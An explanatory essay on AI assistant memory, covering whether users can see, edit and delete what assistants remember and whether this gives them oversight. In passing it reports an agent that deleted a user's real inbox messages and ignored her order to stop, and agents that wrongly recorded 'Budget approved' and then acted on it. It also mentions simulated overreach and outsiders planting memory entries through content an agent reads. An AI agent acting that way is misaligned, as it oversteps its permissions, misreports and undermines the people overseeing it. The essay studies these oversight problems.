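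Google may end up showing memory as both a summary and an exact list. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports an unfinished section of the Gemini app called "Remembered items", which would list text and images that the user had explicitly asked it to remember. The conclusions Gemini drew by itself would appear only in the summary, even though they need more checking than facts people already know they saved.

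### Prototypes from research

Researchers have tried to show people more than the products do. *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes one early tool, Memory Sandbox (2023), which let users edit or remove parts of a chatbot's conversation history, but mentions no test of the tool with users.

They based their own tool on interviews with 40 people in China, most of them students, about how ChatGPT and similar assistants remember. Thirty-five had never opened the page for managing memory. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, so none had used it to choose which entries to keep.

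The researchers suspected that a plain list doesn't help people spot what is private, particularly when the private fact follows only from several harmless ones. They built MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that works in four steps:

1. After the user sends a message, GPT-4o reads the current conversation and the stored memories and infers as many private facts as it can.
2. The plug-in shows each inference in a coloured box beside the chat.
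3. Clicking a box reveals the messages and memories behind the inference, with the telling words highlighted.
4. The user edits or deletes them, and the plug-in changes the stored originals to match.

The colour shows how sensitive the inference is, and the opacity shows how confident the model is in it. With sensitivity s and confidence c both between 0 and 1, the colour is

(red, green, blue, opacity) = (109 + 146s, 172 − 55s, 255 − 138s, c)

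A harmless fact (s = 0) gets a light blue box and a very sensitive one (s = 1) gets a light red box. The box for a weak guess is nearly transparent.

ChatGPT's controls lack the last step. When a user corrects ChatGPT's summary, the original message stays the same. In MemoAnalyzer, Ruth could change the sentence in her March message that revealed her diagnosis and keep the rest of the conversation.

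Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the plug-in on 36 people over five days. Each participant used three systems: MemoAnalyzer, a copy of ChatGPT's memory feature with an ordinary management page, and a manual version with no automatic memory, where they could copy and paste their earlier messages. The tasks concerned work, study and daily life. Afterwards, the researchers had language models infer private facts from the messages and memories of 25 randomly chosen participants.

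GPT-4o inferred 22.3% fewer private facts with MemoAnalyzer than with the copy of ChatGPT, and 4.6% fewer than with the manual version. These figures imply that it inferred about 19% fewer with the manual version than with the copy of ChatGPT (1 − 0.777 / 0.954 ≈ 0.19), so removing automatic memory achieved most of the same gain. MemoAnalyzer protected privacy slightly better than the manual version while keeping automatic memory.

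The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. It reports p-values below 0.01 for the two larger models that made the inferences, but its test statistics give about 0.02. For the smallest model, it reports a p-value below 0.05, but the test statistics give about 0.08, so that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o both flagged the private facts and counted what was left, which favours the plug-in, although a second large model, Qwen-72B, also found a difference.

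Tasks took slightly longer with MemoAnalyzer, an average of 460 seconds compared with 426 for the copy of ChatGPT, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated MemoAnalyzer better at protecting privacy, and 29 of the 36 said its notifications made them more aware of private information. But the researchers assigned the tasks and asked participants to disguise their personal details, so the study can't show how carefully people would protect their own private information, or whether they would still read the boxes after a month.

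Before the user sends a message, Attribution Shield, the tool from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, predicts what ChatGPT would save from it and suggests a more general wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool runs on open models. The researchers either trained them on about 87 examples or put ten examples in the prompt. The models predict a memory in less than half a second.

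*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that over 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the subject to the user. The researchers tested about 36 messages by showing GPT-4o each original beside its reworded version and asking which attributed less to the user's personal actions. GPT-4o chose the reworded version 94.4% of the time for the trained model and every time for the prompted one. Two of the researchers made the same comparison and mostly agreed. They also judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% and 91% of the reworded messages.

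This test on text, with no users, shows that the new wording is less personal than the old, but not that ChatGPT would save nothing about the user. Someone who asks about quitting cannabis every week may still reveal enough for background synthesis to infer that the question is about them. The tool suits questions with general answers, such as whether sertraline can disturb sleep, but would be less help to someone whose dose depends on their weight and other medicines.

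Too many warnings could also make people ignore them. When the researchers prepared their training data, GPT-4o found something to reword in 12,784 (61%) of the 20,921 messages after which ChatGPT had saved nothing. A tool that warned people about every such message would have interrupted them even though ChatGPT saved no memory.

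## Whether seeing and editing memory gives people oversight

A memory page lets a user delete an embarrassing entry. Some researchers hope it can also give people oversight of AI agents, meaning the ability to notice what an agent stores or does, understand it, and change it effectively.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (December 2025), Feng, Kim and colleagues studied 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require. One is memory that users can inspect, correct, delete and add to. Their main reasons are that memory may hold private facts the user doesn't want the agent to consider, or wrong conclusions the user could fix. An agent that has information its user lacks also puts the user in a weak position, and letting the user see its memory reduces that disadvantage.

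Laws already regulate interfaces in this way. Marketing emails in the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union must include an unsubscribe button. A rule about what users see can also force companies to change how their software stores memories, since they can't show a memory that isn't kept in a readable form. Feng and colleagues would also stop companies from hiding the page deep in a settings menu.

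By their own criteria, memory isn't the most urgent target for regulation. They advise regulators to start with features that companies have little reason to build, and most big assistants already have a memory page. A legal requirement would mainly stop companies from weakening that page later.

The case for requiring such memory rests on five premises:

1. The display includes what shapes the agent's behaviour.
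2. People look at it.
3. They understand what an item or rule will do.
4. When they edit it, the behaviour changes to match.
5. This protects them better than the alternatives would.

The first four must all hold at the same time. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### What the display leaves out

ChatGPT's summary and its list of sources can both omit things that affect an answer. A display can also mislead by listing items that have no effect. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term recall, 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions never reached the model. Someone who sees "allergic to penicillin" on a memory page will assume the assistant takes it into account. They may never find out if it doesn't, because they don't see the answer the memory would have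 produced.

The model also writes much of what a memory page displays. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 finds related older memories, shows them to a model with the new messages, and stores what the model writes. In one run, 2,795 conversation turns produced 967 such memories. A page could list all 967 without showing which messages or earlier memories each one came from.

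Companies could fix much of this. Their software selects which items go into the prompt, so it could log them and show users the full log. Establishing which of those items changed the answer is harder. Gemini lets users regenerate an answer without personalisation, but comparing the two answers gives only a hint.

### Whether people look

Xu and colleagues gave 15 people an account with 12 saved memories and a functioning memory page, and asked them to imagine they didn't want the assistant to keep something they had just told it. Three found the page unaided, seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation.

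The sample is so small that the true share of people who look at what the assistant remembers could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%. Ordinary users are probably less likely to look, because these participants had a reason to and a researcher was watching them. Most of the people interviewed for MemoAnalyzer had never opened a page that shows an assistant's memory.

A more prominent button would help people find the memory page once, but oversight also requires them to come back, because the assistant keeps saving new memories. No controlled study seems to have followed ordinary users for months to see whether they return, or whether those who do catch more errors.

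*MemoSync* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 132 developers, in three groups of 44, worked with a coding agent over four sessions. After each session, they saw every stored item and rated how closely it matched what they had wanted stored. They also rated the effort of monitoring and controlling the memory. These measures are useful, but they don't show whether participants would have checked the memory on their own, because the questionnaire showed them every item. All the participants had used AI coding assistants before, so they were probably more willing than most people to inspect an agent's memory.

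### Whether people understand what a rule will do

A person who finds the right entry still has to predict its effects. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, work through a small example. Someone buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace, and an assistant remembers the purchase. The buyer then chooses a rule with two settings:

- Recall: the assistant may or may not state the fact when asked.
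- Recommendations: the assistant may use the purchase for no recommendations, for the original task only, or for any of the buyer's tasks.

Two choices for recall and three for recommendations make six possible rules. None of them lets the assistant use the purchase for another person or treat it as evidence of a lasting taste.

Suppose the assistant previews the buyer's rule with two examples: it may suggest a matching shelf for the workspace, but it may not claim that the buyer generally prefers pale wood. All six rules block the claim about pale wood, so that example doesn't help the buyer work out which rule they have saved. The shelf example eliminates only the two rules that allow no recommendations. The buyer most wants to know whether the desk will influence suggestions for a new home, and the four remaining rules differ on that.

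Most of the possible previews have this weakness. Tonni and Shahid consider 16 requests, which combine two people, two tasks and four purposes. A rule that permits recall and recommendations for the original task allows three of them and blocks 13, so an assistant could show 3 × 13 = 39 pairs of one allowed and one blocked example. A user couldn't identify the rule from any of these pairs. In 3 × 12 = 36 of them, the blocked example doesn't eliminate any possible rule, because every possible rule blocks the same 12 of the 13 requests.

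Three well-chosen tests do identify it. The wording of the requests in this table is illustrative.

| Rule | "Which desk did I buy?" | "Suggest a lamp for my workspace" | "Suggest a bookcase for my new home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, no recommendations | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No recall, original task | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| No recall, any task | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
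| Recall, no recommendations | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Recall, original task | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Recall, any task | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Every row is different, so the three answers together identify the rule. Two tests aren't always enough, because two yes-or-no answers can form only four patterns and there are six rules.

The order of the tests also matters. If the buyer had explicitly stated a preference, there would be 12 possible rules. The two tests that divide those rules most evenly would leave all three recommendation settings open, while a single question about the new home would address the buyer's worry. More complicated rules need more tests. When Tonni and Shahid added expiry dates and made some permissions depend on others, a fixed checklist grew to six requests for a one-off purchase and nine for a stated preference.

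They then tested a weak preview on 20 people. Each person chose a recommendation setting and saw a preview, but its example of a blocked use was one that no setting would allow. Each person then predicted whether the assistant could use the purchase to suggest a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten of the 20 were wrong or unsure about at least one use. Some expected a use that their setting blocked, and others expected their setting to block a use that it allowed. None of these ten said that the outcomes matched what they wanted, but nine of the other ten did.

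The participants were the authors' classmates and friends, and half of them finished the survey in 41 seconds or less. No comparison group saw a better preview, so the pilot can't show that the preview caused the mistakes or that a better one would prevent them. The phrase "only this task" is also ambiguous, since people can disagree about whether furnishing a new apartment continues the old task. Still, the pilot is a reason to doubt that people understand a rule just because they chose it a moment ago.

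People's ratings of their own understanding are more encouraging. When Xu and colleagues added FENCE's standing rules to an ordinary memory page, 12 of 15 participants found the assistant's memory easier to interpret. But the participants didn't have to predict what the assistant would do, and the people who misjudged the desk rule might also have rated their understanding highly before they saw the outcomes.

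### Whether an edit changes behaviour

A correction is more text for the model to read, and the model may not follow it. One participant in the disability interviews gave up correcting an assistant that kept mentioning caregivers and a bottle cap. Failing to follow an instruction is more dangerous in an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

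Deleting an entry is more reliable than correcting it, but copies may survive. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues stored an invented private code in a model's memory, had software write a summary that included it, and then deleted the original message. When they asked for the code, the model gave it exactly in about two-thirds of cases. A matched system that had never received the code never produced it, so the model wasn't guessing.

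The two-thirds figure isn't an estimate for today's assistants, because the summary copied the messages word for word and the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small and old. When the software recorded which messages each summary drew on and rebuilt the affected summaries after a deletion, the model never recovered the code. Provenance records can therefore make deletion work if they are complete. By contrast, *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

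Removing every copy of a fact may still not be enough, because other messages can imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets and put them into long invented conversations. In one kind of case, a contract mentions a company, an official filing shows who owns it, and notes about a dinner reveal whom the owner is married to. No single record links the spouse to the company, but the three together do.

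Call the messages that state the secret D, and call each smallest combination of other messages that implies it S. A deletion X removes the secret only if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

The set of deleted messages must include every direct statement of the secret and break every chain of clues to it. The average secret had about 16 chains, although deleting three well-chosen messages could break them all.

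The researchers asked a multiple-choice question about each secret, first having the assistant find the evidence through its own search, then giving the model all the surviving evidence directly. The table shows the results for a system that stores every message and runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| What the system deletes | Correct through its own search | Correct when given the surviving evidence |
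|---|---|---|
| The messages that state the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Those and ten top search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Those and ten messages chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% |

Across five memory designs and four models, deleting only the direct statements left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable from the remaining evidence. After the model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable.

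These figures describe a hard case, because the researchers planted the clues and then gave the model every one that survived. But they cast doubt on how people check that a deletion has worked. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study asked an assistant to forget a phone number and then asked for the number. Another suggested opening a new chat and asking there. In *MemCut*, such a test would often have reassured the user even though the evidence was still in the store.

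No controlled study seems to have measured how reliably edits on the memory pages of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini change later answers.

### Whether another safeguard works better

A memory page usually lets people review what has already happened. They could instead approve each step, have a model screen the steps first, or set rules in advance. Yan compared these three options by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

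One group approved or denied each action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
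|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than reviewing each action. They also blocked about 14.5 points less than model screening, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably save time, since people also had to set them.

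Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

The "never" rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 cases of overreach, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants. If they had approved only 40% of those, the same rate as people who reviewed everything, the group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach and matched full review. Perhaps people who have set rules relax about whatever the rules don't block, but the study can't show why this group approved more.

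Nothing real was at stake for the participants, and the study took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited more people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the original participants showed a similar gap. The study covers actions, and no controlled study seems to have made the same comparison for memory.

Requiring approval for every action worked best over 18 actions, but participants spent about eight seconds on each approval. At that pace, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need more than two hours of its user's attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, where people stop reading each one closely. They also argue that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to catch its mistakes. Their position paper doesn't measure how quickly these effects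 develop, but an 11-minute study was probably too short to show much of either.

Approving every memory before it is saved would be similarly tiring. In the chats that *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined, ChatGPT saved something after about one user message in eleven. Some cautious users would accept that many interruptions, but most would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Approving every use of a memory could mean a request before almost every answer.

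Standing rules may suit memory better than they suited Yan's agent. FENCE protects every category by default without asking each time, so its rules determine what it blocks. A mistaken block also does less harm, because the user can usually repeat the fact. But these rules work only if the software recognises the topic. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model that FENCE uses missed 18% of the sensitive topics that human labellers had marked. Their user study measured what people thought of FENCE, not how much unwanted information it kept out over time.

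How much control people feel they have doesn't reliably show which safeguard works. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three groups. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some users of AI companions felt more in control of how the companion saw them, but another was sure that the company would "keep a copy on their side of things". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that people will trust a system more if they can see, understand and challenge its memory, even if the company still remembers far more than they do. If so, a memory page could make people less careful without making them much safer.

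### Agents that work for days

When a chatbot's memory is wrong, the user can ignore the bad answer it leads to, but an agent may act on a wrong memory before anyone reads it. Suppose an agent organising an office move proposes a budget on Monday, gets no reply from the manager, and notes "Budget approved" (a mistake agents made in the tests of Hermes and OpenJarvis). It hires movers on Tuesday and orders furniture on Wednesday. If the manager reads the notes on Thursday, she can correct the entry in seconds, but she still has to cancel the movers and the furniture.

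A user may also have a lot to read. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of twelve AI companions that can act on their own. The designs include dated diary files, and separate journals about the companion, the user and their relationship, which the software feeds into later prompts. The software scores some memories for importance and emotional tone, and can archive those with low scores. A user could read every file and still not know which entries the companion would load next.

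Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, messages and tool calls faster than people can review them, and spread them across parts of a system that may change or disappear. They connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. After the agent has run smoothly for a week, the manager may not remember which decisions she made and which the agent made.

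Better interfaces could make the notes easier to manage. Jiexi Xu (2025), in *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents*, proposes a timeline on which users can pin a memory, strike it out or condense it. The software gives each memory a score:

S = αR + βE + γU

R is how recent the memory is, E is how relevant it is to the current task, and U is the user's rating. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts, and the software drops memories that score below a threshold. Striking out a memory sets U to 0.

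Under the published procedure, striking out a note may not remove it. Suppose every weight is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. A new note with R = 1 and E = 0.8 still scores 1.8 after the manager strikes it out, so it stays. An old note that she never touched, with R = 0.1, E = 0.3 and the neutral rating of 1, scores 1.4 and is removed. Jiexi Xu describes striking out as marking a memory for immediate deletion or condensing, so a finished product would presumably add that step. Condensing can still preserve the central facts, which isn't what most people mean by "forget". The paper's tests used only simulations, with simulated feedback instead of real users.

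An agent that loads its notes at the start of a session, as Claude Code does, may keep working from the old text after the user edits the file. Outsiders can also plant entries in an agent's memory through content it reads.

For actions that are hard to undo, users therefore need a control that works before the agent acts. Two of Feng and colleagues' other five features are controls of this kind. One lets users interrupt the agent or take over, and the other lets them set rules for when the agent must ask permission. Yan's results suggest that permission rules will help only if people refuse some of the requests.

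### What partial visibility is good for

Supporters of visible memory can reply that an incomplete display can still be useful. Users can easily recognise many errors without knowing how the software works. Most of the memories that users rejected in the *ConMem* data were wrong, and the user may be the only person who can spot such errors.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an AI companion over time, one participant found that the companion "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and treated occasional activities as regular habits. An editable entry would have let this person try to correct the mistake, which is better than having no way to correct it, even if the correction is unreliable.

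This reply is convincing for ordinary factual errors but weaker for accurate memories that come up in the wrong conversation, because those entries look correct when a user reviews them. Being able to see and edit memory also helps only people who check it, although someone with a pressing reason, such as a divorce or a new job, may search harder than the participants in a study.

Readable records also let outsiders check what individual users can't. The audits of donated accounts showed how seldom users had asked for the memories ChatGPT saved, which would be hard to see from one person's memory page. An audit needs some willing donors and a few researchers, so it can work even if most users don't check their own memories. But the company has to keep providing usable records, and ChatGPT's exports apparently no longer include memory entries. To bring them back, a law would need to require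 an export of what the assistant stored, when, and from which source, in addition to a page where users can view their memories.

Feng and colleagues recommend that safety institutes and independent evaluators check that required features work as they appear to. They also want tests with real users, in case a rule backfires. Evaluators could adapt Saleh and colleagues' method for the first task. They could set up two matching accounts, enter a secret in one, delete the secret, and see whether that account can still produce it. This would not require access to the company's code. Checking for clues that the assistant's own search misses would be harder, because the company would have to let evaluators examine the memory store directly.
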